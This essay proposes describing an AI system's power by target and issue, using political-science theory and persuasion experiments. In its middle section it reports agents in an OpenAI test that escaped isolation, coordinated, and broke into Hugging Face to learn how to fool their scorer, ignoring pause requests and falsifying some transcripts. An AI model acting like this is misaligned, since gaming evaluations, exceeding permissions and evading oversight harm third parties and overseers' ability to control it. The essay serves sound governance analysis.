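# Describing an AI system's power by target and issue instead of by a single number

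## Power over whom, and on what

A power profile is a table that describes what an AI system can get people and institutions to do, instead of giving the system a single score for its overall power. Each entry covers one person or group and one decision, and states how much and how reliably the system can affect that decision, and what it must use or give up to do so. This structure comes from political science, where many scholars since the 1950s have held that "X is powerful" is incomplete without saying over whom and in what matter.

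Two British examples show how much an AI system's power can vary by target and issue. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults and had chatbots urge many of them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, participants had to enter a name and email address on a separate website. In the first of two studies, people urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the second study, the gap was 19.7 points.

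The other example is a tax appeal, the First-tier Tribunal's *Bodrul Zzaman v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The tax authority, HMRC, had charged Zzaman £2,501 because he earned over £50,000 in a year when he also received child benefit. He prepared his written case with the help of an AI tool. The tribunal praised the tool's ingenuity but found that the precedents cited did not support his arguments, and it dismissed the appeal.

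These cases illustrate the point but are not a controlled comparison. The petition signers were in a paid survey, which gave the chatbots a captive audience they might not get elsewhere, and Zzaman is one man with one tool. Tax Journal reported that in January 2026 the same tribunal allowed an appeal against the same kind of charge by R. Huish, another taxpayer who used AI. Whether using AI changed the outcome depends on what the tribunal would have decided without it, and the modern theory of power starts from this question.

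### What B would not otherwise do

In the political scientist Robert Dahl's view, the root idea of power is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. *The Concept of Power* (1957) illustrates this with two examples. In the first, a man on a street corner says to himself that he commands all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would credit him with power over traffic, because they would have kept right anyway. In the second, a policeman stands at an intersection where most cars go straight ahead and orders them to turn. He has power over the drivers because they turn when most would otherwise have gone straight.

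Dahl's test depends on what would have happened otherwise. In a 2023 tax appeal, a taxpayer named Felicity Harber relied on nine earlier decisions that an AI had invented. The judge noted that her ruling would have been the same without them, the Law Gazette reported. The AI therefore had no power over the ruling in Dahl's sense, but it did affect the judge's working hours. Cattell (2026) recounts in *AI at the tax tribunal* that the tribunal spent considerable time establishing that the cases did not exist.

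Dahl also required that A's act come before B's response and that some connection link the two. Both conditions matter when one tries to find out who runs something. In Dahl's example, a company president announces policies and the top officials comply at once, but each policy came first from the head of sales. A manager who issues all of a chatbot's recommendations under her own name would look just as powerful to an outsider.

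Dahl's measure of power does not depend on what A intends, so a researcher can record what a chatbot can do without first deciding whether it wants anything. Dahl also limited his analysis to relations among people, mainly to keep it manageable. Putting an AI system in A's place relaxes that limit only for A, since the B whose conduct changes is still a person or a group of people.

Knowing only that A has some power over B doesn't tell us much. Dahl's example was that the president has power over Congress, which is true but nearly useless. A fuller statement gives the base of A's power (the resources A can draw on), the means (what A does with them), the scope (the responses A can bring about in B), and the amount, which Dahl expressed as a difference between two probabilities. For example, a veto is a base, and the threat to use it is a means.

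Dahl used "domain", the remaining term, in passing as another word for base, but later writers use it for the people over whom power is held. The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* defines scope as the acts for which A's power over B is greater than zero, and domain as the persons over whom A's power is greater than zero. David Baldwin, a scholar of statecraft, gives examples of both in his handbook chapter *Power and International Relations*. Japan and North Korea may differ in scope, with Japan having more influence on economic questions than on military ones and North Korea the reverse. Russia has a smaller domain than the Soviet Union had.

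The *holder* is the party that has power. The *target* is the person, group, institution or state that the holder has power over, and the *issue* is the target's decision, belief or action that the holder can influence.

| | President and Senate | Petition chatbots | Zzaman's AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Patronage, the veto, standing with voters | Fluency, facts about the cause, a listener with a fee | Legal material the tool could find or generate |
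| Means | Promising judgeships | A seven-minute conversation | A written statement of case |
| Issue (scope) | Whether to override a veto | Whether to sign | Whether the £2,501 charge stands |
| Target (domain) | The Senate | UK adults taking a survey | A two-member tribunal |

Changing minds about nuclear disarmament and collecting signatures for it may be separate issues, which a single rating for "persuasiveness" would combine. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one study and eight persuasion strategies in another. In neither study did the effect on people's support for a petition correlate with the effect on signing it, though with so few conditions they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. In the second study, packing the conversation with information about the issue was among the best strategies for shifting opinion but the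 worst for producing signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others). The people affected also differed. In an exploratory analysis, opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

### Power over and power to

So far, power has meant power *over* somebody. In an older usage, power is the ability to bring something about, whether or not anyone else's conduct changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* traces this "power to" back to Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as the present means to some future apparent good. It also reports the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's point that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able".

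Power to do something is different from power over someone. Software that sorts a million records overnight has only the first kind. Each kind often leads to the other. A chatbot that talks a minister into signing a permit has power over her and, through her, some power to get a port built. A system that can do what no one else can do for a hospital may give its owner power over the hospital. Still, an assessment that establishes one kind has not established the other. The distinction matters for AI because a power profile records power over others, while the best-known single-number measures in the field start from what an agent could bring about in its surroundings, which is power to do something.

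Some writers narrow "power over" further. *Interpersonal Power* distinguishes it from force, which leaves B no choice, and from manipulation, in which A controls B's information or options without asking B to comply. Dahl and Baldwin use "power" broadly, to cover all kinds of influence and control. The broad sense is safer to use when describing AI systems, because the narrow one would exclude a system that steered people by choosing what they read.

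### A bridge hand at a poker table

The United States had more military strength than any state before it but could not achieve its aims in Vietnam. Small allies get their way with large ones. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin named this recurring surprise the "paradox of unrealized power" and set out two ways to explain it.

One explanation for why a strong party loses is that it had what it needed but lacked the skill or the will to use it. The other is that whoever estimated its power wrongly assumed that resources useful in one contest would be useful in another. Bombers loaded with nuclear weapons, for example, may deter a nuclear attack but be no help in rescuing, at short notice, the *Pueblo*, an American navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968.

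Baldwin prefers the second explanation for two reasons. Analysts can use the first to defend any estimate, however silly. He imagines an analyst who cannot understand how a country with so many two-headed goats lost a world war, and who concludes that its leaders must have lacked commitment. The first explanation also draws attention away from the target. A threatened beating will not move a masochist, however well A delivers the threat. Baldwin accepts that skill matters, but he counts it as one more resource. He wants estimates to include the chance of a bungled attempt from the outset, so that analysts can't use it as an excuse later.

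Zzaman's appeal fits both explanations in part. The First-tier Tribunal advised writing clearer prompts, asking the tool to cite specific paragraphs, and checking its output, which fits the first explanation. Following that advice might have removed the irrelevant precedents. It would not have saved his argument that the charge was unfair to single-income families, because the tribunal has no authority to consider whether tax law is fair, though unfairness can be a strong argument in a petition. It also would not have helped his claim that a phone call in June 2021 had signaled his intention to appeal, because the statute required written notice.

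Resources can even become liabilities. Baldwin remarks that threatening voters with nuclear attack guarantees defeat in a New Haven mayoral election. Cattell describes a milder example from a 2026 tax tribunal case, *Elden*. The tribunal explained that once flaws turn up in a document written with AI, particularly flaws that nobody corrects, it treats the rest of the document with great caution. A litigant who relies on fluent AI prose may therefore start at a disadvantage to one who writes three plain paragraphs.

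Baldwin recommends a remedy from Harold and Margaret Sprout, who studied international politics at Princeton. They insisted that any estimate of a state's capabilities be made within a "policy-contingency framework", which specifies who is trying, or might try, to get whom to do what. Their full version also specifies the time, place and means. The requirement applies equally to potential power and power in use. Baldwin argues that estimating what Guatemala could achieve requires knowing whether the issue is a border dispute with El Salvador or a trade agreement with the United States.

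The Sprouts conceded that a list covering all nations in all imaginable contingencies would run to millions of combinations, but they replied that nobody needs most of them. A military confrontation between Canada and the United States, for example, seemed too remote to include. Critics including the international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Stefano Guzzini have suggested that so much specification makes it nearly impossible to predict or generalize. Baldwin answers that a framework can be as broad as the analyst's purpose allows, so one entry may cover many similar targets or a whole family of decisions. That seems right, but remote cases are harder to rule out with AI than with states, because a new model has little history from which to judge what is remote, and some of the contingencies that worry people most have few precedents or none.

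### The attraction of a single number

A scalar measure of power uses one number to describe everything a system can do. AI researchers had practical reasons to want one. They can use it without listing targets, which suits work on agents in simulated mazes, where there are no voters or judges. They can also use it without listing goals, which helps when nobody knows what goals a future system will have. Empowerment, for example, is the amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the future state of its surroundings, and this definition mentions no goal. A single number also lets researchers rank two systems, or compare one system before and after an upgrade. Profiles often give no such ranking, since one system may have more power over voters and the other over software firms.

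Students of world politics tried the same thing. Baldwin's example of how not to proceed is a 1975 book by Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, which scored forty nations with the formula

P = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Here C stands for population and territory, E for economic capability, M for military capability, S for strategic purpose and W for the will to pursue it. The Soviet Union scored 67.5 and the United States 35. Because S and W multiply everything else, two countries with identical land, industry and arms can get very different totals depending on Cline's opinion of their strategies, and he gave high marks for clear plans of international aggrandizement. The formula doesn't specify a target or an issue, but S still reflects a view about which goals count.

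A single number could describe an AI system's power if power worked like money. A euro can buy a haircut or a book, so a bank balance sums up what its owner can buy. Economists call this property fungibility, and Baldwin thinks political resources have little of it. He advises assuming that a resource works only in its own setting until evidence shows that it carries over. He does consider some resources more fungible than others, and ranks information near the top, along with money and time. A general-purpose language model may well carry over between settings better than a fleet of bombers does, so his assumption is less secure for AI than it was for states. Whether it holds for AI has to be measured. The petition experiments somewhat support Baldwin, since success at changing opinions did not predict success at getting signatures.

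Dahl's more basic objection was that power over different people or on different issues can be compared only if someone first decides to treat those people and issues as comparable, and that only the purpose of a particular inquiry can justify that decision. He could get each of ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon examination almost without fail, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit, but he thought those facts alone did not settle who had more power. He made the same complaint about a study of a large Southern city that had asked local leaders to pick the ten people they would choose to decide on a project, without saying what kind of project. The answers produced a pyramid with a few people at the top, but nobody could tell whether the same few prevailed on taxes, schools and bringing in new industry,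 or whether different people did. When Dahl and two colleagues ranked United States senators by influence, they drew up one list for foreign policy and another for taxes and the economy.

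## What one entry in a power profile must state

An entry in a power profile has eleven fields. Most of them come from Dahl and the Sprouts: who has the power, over whom, on what issue, by what means, in what circumstances, compared with what, and how far the holder changes the odds. The others cover how steady the effect is, what it costs each side, and how good the evidence is. For the petition chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' second study, the entry would look roughly like this:

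| Field | Petition chatbots |
|---|---|
| Holder | A chatbot that researchers set up to urge people to sign |
| Target | UK adults taking a paid survey |
| Issue | Whether to sign a petition, giving a name and email address |
| Means | A conversation of about seven minutes |
| Circumstances | An online survey with a captive audience |
| Baseline | A conversation with an AI about something neutral |
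| Effect on the odds | 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign |
| Reliability | From 16.2 to 23.7 points, depending on the strategy |
| Cost to the holder | Computation for one conversation, plus the participant's fee |
| Cost of refusal | Little or nothing |
| Quality of evidence | A large experiment that counted signatures, but only among survey takers |

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

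An entry must state a target and an issue. If it reads only "the chatbot is persuasive", a reader may expect the chatbot to persuade a tribunal judge. Baldwin compares omitting the target and issue to judging whether an architect has enough raw materials without asking if he plans to build a birdhouse or a cathedral.

An entry must state the system's means because a method that works on one issue may fail on another, even with the same target. Baldwin notes that a pleasant smile may get the boss's attention, but getting a raise may take a threat to quit. Anyone who wants to reduce a system's power also needs to know its means, since many safeguards work by taking them away.

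Circumstances include the date, the place, and the system's tools and permissions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. An assessor who left out permissions might give both the same entry. The date also matters. Baldwin points out that oil and uranium gave nobody power before the 19th century, because nobody had a use for them. An entry about an AI system can go out of date within months if the developer updates the model or the system's targets learn to recognize its approach.

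The same system can look strong or weak depending on the baseline. If the petition chatbots were compared with a human volunteer making the same case, instead of with a neutral chat, their gain might be close to zero or negative. A charity thinking of replacing its volunteers needs that comparison. An official worried about mass automated campaigning would do better to compare the chatbots with no campaign at all.

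The effect on the odds is Dahl's difference between two probabilities, measured from the baseline. Without this field, an entry would not distinguish a system that sways one person in a hundred from one that sways ninety. Reliability is a separate field because systems with the same average effect can differ in how consistently they produce it. Suppose one chatbot raises the probability of an outcome by 20 percentage points in every setting, while another raises it by 100 points in one setting out of five and by nothing in the rest. Both average 20 points, but only the second can guarantee the outcome, and only in that one setting.

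An entry must state what the holder spends to exert its power, because otherwise a campaign that spends a million dollars per vote looks as threatening as one that spends a cent. It must also state what the target loses by refusing, because otherwise good advice and blackmail look alike whenever they succeed equally often. People who turned down the petition chatbot lost little or nothing, which is a large part of why its power over them seems tolerable.

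### Whose power did the Hugging Face intrusion show?

The holder is often the hardest field to fill in for an AI system. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses an AI model and tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing which model the agents ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then announced that the models were its own. The reported number of agents also rose, from one or two in early accounts to roughly 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

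The larger figure comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. METR concluded that they did this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face said the agents reached five customer datasets, according to a summary of its statement in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

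A single agent is the weakest candidate for the holder field. One agent acted as a coordinator, and METR estimated that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. But together the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments. An assessor who tested one agent by itself would have recorded too little power.

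The model is a better candidate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained that model for capabilities including persistence and collaboration among agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That share doesn't show how much GPT-5.6 Sol mattered, since the attack might have gone just as far without it.

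OpenAI (2026) wrote in a July 28 update that it had never intended to release the research model and had since deactivated it. An assessor who profiled only OpenAI's products would therefore have had no entry for the main model behind the attack. But an entry that named only the model would overstate its power by implying that any copy could do the same. These copies ran under reduced safeguards, on shared infrastructure, and with help from hundreds of others.

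The group of agents fits the facts best, since it was the group that got into Hugging Face's servers. It was also short-lived and badly organized. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and most of the activity ended when their runs did. Regulators can't license such a group and courts can't fine it, so an entry that named only the group would be accurate but not much use.

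OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, roles that different parties often hold when other companies build on a product. It trained the model, set the test, supplied the computers and chose the safeguards. It did not ask for the intrusion. The broadcaster KQED reported that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. By Dahl's measure, OpenAI still had power here, because the measure ignores intentions and starting the test raised the odds of a break-in. But OpenAI caused the intrusion without directing it. It may well have been able to direct such an attack, but the incident didn't show whether it could.

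OpenAI also had the power to stop its agents, but only once it noticed what they were doing. The attack began on July 11, and OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. KQED reported that by then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public. Xinhua reported that the suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whatever the court decides, a party can be responsible for an outcome without having had power over it. For example, a dog's owner may have to pay when it bites a postman,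 even if the owner didn't direct it to bite.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026), a proposal for tracking who may decide what inside a company, offers a more general reason to name whoever configures an agent. Shariff argues that when companies adopt AI agents, leverage moves to whoever controls the agents' objectives and permissions. That is a sensible default for agents that mostly follow instructions, but it fits the Hugging Face case less well because those agents went beyond both their task and their permissions.

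One way to choose among candidates is to ask, for each, what the target would have done without it if everything else had stayed the same. If any one agent had been missing, the attack would probably have gone ahead. It would probably have stalled if the agents had been unable to communicate, and it would not have happened if OpenAI had not run the test. The group and OpenAI therefore both qualify. The assessor can write an entry for each but must not add the two together, because that would count one intrusion twice.

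The holder named in the main entry should be the smallest party that can produce the effect with the means listed. The assessor should also note who set the holder's task, who can stop it and who is accountable for what it does. In this case, the holder is a group of about 700 agents, mostly running OpenAI's internal model. The target is Hugging Face, and the issue is who may use its servers and read its customers' data. OpenAI set the task and could stop the agents once it knew. A California court will consider whether OpenAI is liable.

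Naming the smallest party keeps a developer's profile from including everything its products do, but it can hide the people who direct that party. The petition chatbot, for example, could not choose its petition. A charity that could switch it from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare should have its own entry, because the charity decides which cause gets the signatures.

An assessor can't fill in the cost field without first deciding who holds the power. The agents gave up very little in the intrusion, at most a failed test. OpenAI lost the use of a research model, delayed the training of other models and now faces a lawsuit.

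*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) draws on the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the capacity to shape the frameworks within which others act, and locates it in control over finance, cloud platforms, supply chains and standards. A cloud company's power over an AI developer can have its own entry, with the developer as the target and the terms of access as the issue. Entries are worse at capturing the power of a company that helped write the standards everyone else takes for granted, because no single decision shows it.

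### How good is the evidence?

The last field separates measurements from inferences. METR's investigation was unusually detailed, drawing on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although METR wrote that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

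The count of agents is therefore more certain than the account of their motives, which depends more on interpreting their reasoning. Neither gives a probability, because one intrusion shows that such a group could break into Hugging Face in July 2026, but not how often it would succeed in repeated tests. The entry therefore has to leave the fields for the effect on the odds and for reliability mostly blank.

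Public records may also be incomplete. According to Xinhua, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, a profile built from OpenAI's public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

### Which entries to write

A profile with five possible holders, twenty kinds of target, twenty issues and three sets of circumstances already has 6,000 entries. The Sprouts shortened their own list by dropping contingencies that were remote or had a self-evident balance of capabilities. Dropping self-evident cases works well for AI too. For example, a navigation app can clearly get drivers to turn left, so that entry doesn't need an experiment.

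Likelihood is harder to judge, because an assessor may be relying on a barrier that has already failed. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet in late May 2026. In June, a careful assessor might well have dismissed a break-in at Hugging Face as unlikely, since the agents were supposed to have no internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant what the team had seen was.

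A workable rule for choosing entries has four steps:

1. Write down the decision that the profile is meant to inform, such as whether to release a model or buy a product.
2. Keep an entry if some plausible finding would change that decision. Keep an unlikely entry too if the harm would be severe, unless somebody has tested whatever is supposed to prevent it.
3. Split an entry when its parts might call for different decisions, and merge entries that would not.
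4. List what was left out, so that nobody reads a missing entry as a finding of no power.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy a system that drafts discharge letters. It needs an entry on whether doctors sign drafts containing errors they would not have made themselves, but not an entry on voters. The entry should report junior and senior doctors separately if juniors might catch far fewer errors, because the hospital could then limit the system to senior staff. A split that wouldn't affect the hospital's decision, such as one by surname, is unnecessary.

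This rule gives different users different profiles of the same system. A hospital and an election regulator may share hardly any entries, which makes systems hard to compare across users. That seems acceptable, since a list long enough to serve everybody would be mostly blank.

### The nearest existing proposals

A brief search in December 2026 found no published proposal that uses all eleven fields for AI systems, though one may exist. The closest proposals each cover part of the format.

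Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's "agentic profiles" rate an AI agent on four scales. Autonomy is how far it can act without human direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect its environment. Goal complexity is how intricate its goals can be, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They give Waymo's driverless car level 4 for efficacy and level 2 for generality, and ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, level 2 for efficacy and level 3 for generality. Each profile is more informative than a single score for "agency" would be.

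These profiles describe the agent but name no target. The efficacy level combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or reached only through people. Level 3 covers complete control of a simulation, a substantial effect through human intermediaries, or a minor effect on the physical world. A chatbot has the same efficacy level whether it is talking to petition signers or drafting an argument for a tax tribunal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy only a "loose proxy" for causal power and want more specific analysis for each sector. Their scales would still help with the holder and circumstances fields, especially since they stress that the same model's profile can change greatly with its tools and surroundings.

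Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, start from power instead of agency. They distinguish five kinds:

- economic power, over resources and incentives
- epistemic power, over data and information systems
- narrative power, over how people interpret events
- authoritative power, which depends on people accepting an actor's legitimacy
- physical power, over movement, force and access.

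The paper then charts how each kind of power might appear in people, the state, enterprises and AI. For example, it lists robotics under AI's physical power.

The chart helps catch omissions. An assessor with ten entries on persuasion and none on money has probably overlooked something. But its cells do not specify whom each actor has power over, even though Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe power as relational. Giving AI its own column also separates it from the enterprises that run it. For the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents would go in one column and OpenAI in another, with nothing to connect them.

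One of their examples shows what naming targets would add. They report that a fraud-detection system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims, and that frontline staff relied on its output. "AI has authoritative power" describes this only loosely. A profile would have one entry for the system's power over staff on the issue of which claims to investigate, and another for the department's power over claimants on the issue of what they must do to keep their benefits. Better training for staff might reduce the system's power over them without changing the department's power over claimants.

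Shariff's framework looks most like an entry in a power profile. Each record has six elements: an actor, an action, an object, a context, a chain of justification, and a number for the gap between authority on paper and authority in practice. But the framework describes the right to decide, which is not the same as power. For example, if a manager must approve the large invoices that an AI agent recommends paying, she has the authority to decide on them. The agent still has power over her if she approves everything it recommends, including invoices she would otherwise have rejected.

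Shariff intends his number to catch such gaps, but he has not yet tested it on a real organization. His six elements also include no baseline, so a record would look the same whether a manager defers to the agent or checks each invoice and happens to agree.

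## How much the system changes the odds, and how reliably

The effect on the odds has a simple formula. Let p1 be the probability that B responds in a certain way when A acts, and p2 the probability that B responds in that way when A does nothing. The amount of A's power is then

M = p1 − p2

where M stands for *Macht*, the German word for power. Because M is a difference between probabilities, its unit is the percentage point, whereas empowerment comes in bits. The table below works through Dahl's invented examples. Jones is one of his students, and the book is *The Great Transformation*, Karl Polanyi's history of the market economy.

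| A's act | B's response | p1 | p2 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president appeals on television for a tax increase | The Senate raises taxes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dahl politely asks Jones to read the book over the holidays | Jones reads it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dahl threatens to fail Jones if he doesn't read it | Jones reads it | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Dahl speaks up for federal aid to education | Two-thirds of Democratic senators support it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
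| Senator Johnson, the majority leader, works for the same aid | Two-thirds of Democratic senators support it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dahl asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn | The son stays home | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A high p1 is not by itself evidence of power. Dahl's support for education funding has a higher p1 than the president's television appeal, but the senators would have acted the same way without Dahl. Johnson's p1 is 0.8, but the proposal already had a 0.6 chance without him, so he raised it by only 0.2.

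The lawn example illustrates negative power. The boy would have stayed home if his father had said nothing, but he goes swimming because of the request. Dahl admitted that people don't ordinarily call this power. A chatbot could have it too, for example by pressing a cause so hard that listeners turn against it. Negative power can even be useful to someone who knows about it, such as a neighbor who wants the boy out of the house and can get him out by reminding his father about the lawn. The sign of M depends on which response the researcher chooses to count.

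### The senator who always wins

The hard part of measuring M is p2, because it describes something that did not happen. Dahl and his colleagues ran into this with their ranking of senators, which covered 34 of them and used votes from 1946 to 1954. Ideally, they would have compared how often bills passed when a senator worked for them, worked against them, or did nothing. Call those three probabilities f, a and n. The senator's power as a supporter is f − n, his power as an opponent is n − a, and the two add up to

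(f − n) + (n − a) = f − a

The n cancels out, which was convenient because a roll call shows only who voted for and against, not who stayed out of the fight before the vote. The researchers took each senator's vote as a sign of which side he had worked for.

Dahl called the resulting flaw the problem of the chameleon. Suppose a senator takes no position on anything, guesses which side will win, and votes with it. If he always guesses right, every bill he votes for passes (f = 1) and every bill he votes against fails (a = 0). He gets the highest possible score, even though he has no power over the Senate and is himself under its power. The final ranking by Dahl and his colleagues compared senators in pairs, but it had the same weakness, because a senator who copied one powerful colleague would have ranked as high as that colleague.

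In principle, counting a chameleon's votes as having no influence would fix this. But that requires a record of what each senator did before the vote, and Dahl doubted that anyone could collect enough of these records.

An AI assistant that agrees with whatever its user already meant to do is also a chameleon. Suppose a woman has given notice on her flat and asks a chatbot whether she should move to Leeds. It encourages her, and she goes. The developer might find from its logs that users follow the chatbot's advice 95% of the time, but that figure is only p1. If 95% of them would have done the same without asking, M is zero.

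Asking users how seriously they take a chatbot's advice can overstate its influence. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Some had no chatbot, while the rest discussed personal matters every other day with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the agreeing chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with the other two. By that measure the agreeing chatbot appears most influential, though some of its users presumably intended to act that way already.

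Flattery can still change something other than the decision. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model. Those who got a flattering model rated their own behavior 1.04 points more right, and their willingness to repair the relationship 0.49 points lower, than those who got a less flattering one. But Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people and found that they blamed the other person no more after one conversation with an agreeing chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. A profile could therefore give an agreeable assistant an M of zero for whether its user starts a quarrel and a positive M for whether she refuses to apologize afterward.

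An assistant that users like less can also have more power over them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with one set up to be objective. Users trusted the objective assistant less and were less satisfied with it, but they lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary assistant.

### Letting chance supply the baseline

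A randomized experiment can estimate p2 for a group of people. Researchers randomly assign people to talk to either a persuasive chatbot or an AI that discusses something neutral. Since the groups differ only by chance, the second group's behavior is a fair estimate of what the first would have done without the persuasive chatbot. The researchers also choose which side the chatbot argues, so it can't succeed by picking the side the user already leans toward.

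Comparing the same people's views before and after a conversation is less reliable. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had chatbots argue against most participants' initial views, and they caution that the total change in those views is not a clean measure of persuasion. One reason is that people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between.

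Even a good experiment gives only an average effect. If a chatbot raises signing by 20 percentage points, it may have persuaded 20 people in every 100 to sign and put off nobody, or persuaded 30 and put off 10 who would otherwise have signed. The result doesn't distinguish these cases, because each person either has the conversation or doesn't, and we can't observe what they would have done otherwise.

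Many persuasion experiments record how far people move on a 100-point scale of agreement, which isn't M in Dahl's strict sense. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points or that one person in ten switched from total opposition to total support. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues do measure M, because signing a petition is a yes-or-no response.

### Opinions, signatures and money

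The petition experiments are the best evidence so far that a profile needs separate entries for separate issues. The researchers measured several actions besides signing. In the second study, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 points but raised the share of people who directed a small charity payment to the petition's sponsor by only 6.1 points. In the first study, people could click a screen up to 100 times to earn money for the sponsor. The persuasive chatbots increased clicks by only 2.3 per person, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when one petition, on child poverty, was excluded.

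The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Both estimates are imprecise because the studies had so few conditions. A rough calculation gives 95% intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second.

In both studies, conditions in which people felt they had learned more produced bigger shifts in opinion (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but not more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). In the first study, telling the chatbot to give information about the issue almost tripled its effect on support for the petition compared with other instructions, but signing rose by about 12 points with that instruction and 13 without it. In the second study, the information strategy produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies, so it would be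 a poor choice for a campaign manager who wants signatures, despite its effect on opinions.

Targets should also be divided into supporters and non-supporters, since the chatbots changed opinions mainly among non-supporters and gained signatures mainly from supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters were already too near the top of the scale to agree more, and concluded that this did not explain the difference. If the split holds up in further tests, a referendum campaign should look at the entry for opponents and undecided voters, while a charity collecting signatures should look at the entry for its supporters.

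Information can change behavior when it is about the behavior itself. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They instructed an AI model to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised giving by an average of 21 pence per person. Professional canvassers, whose firm had previously worked for the same charity, raised it by about 7 pence, nearly 15 pence less than the model. The canvassers had to type their messages, though, and they usually work face to face.

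The same team also found that, in arguments over policy, the AI models beat debating champions who had practiced against them by 4.1 points on the agreement scale. The models wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the champions' speed and message length, the difference fell to zero. A profile should list rapid, lengthy replies among the means, because a platform that limited their speed and length could remove much of the model's lead.

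### Variation among models, people and places

The largest of these studies is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults, covering 707 political issues in all. The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, but it varied a good deal:

| What differed | Difference in effect (points) |
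|---|---|
| Ten times more computation used to train the model | 1.6 |
| Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Listeners who disagreed at the start, compared with all listeners | 5.8 |

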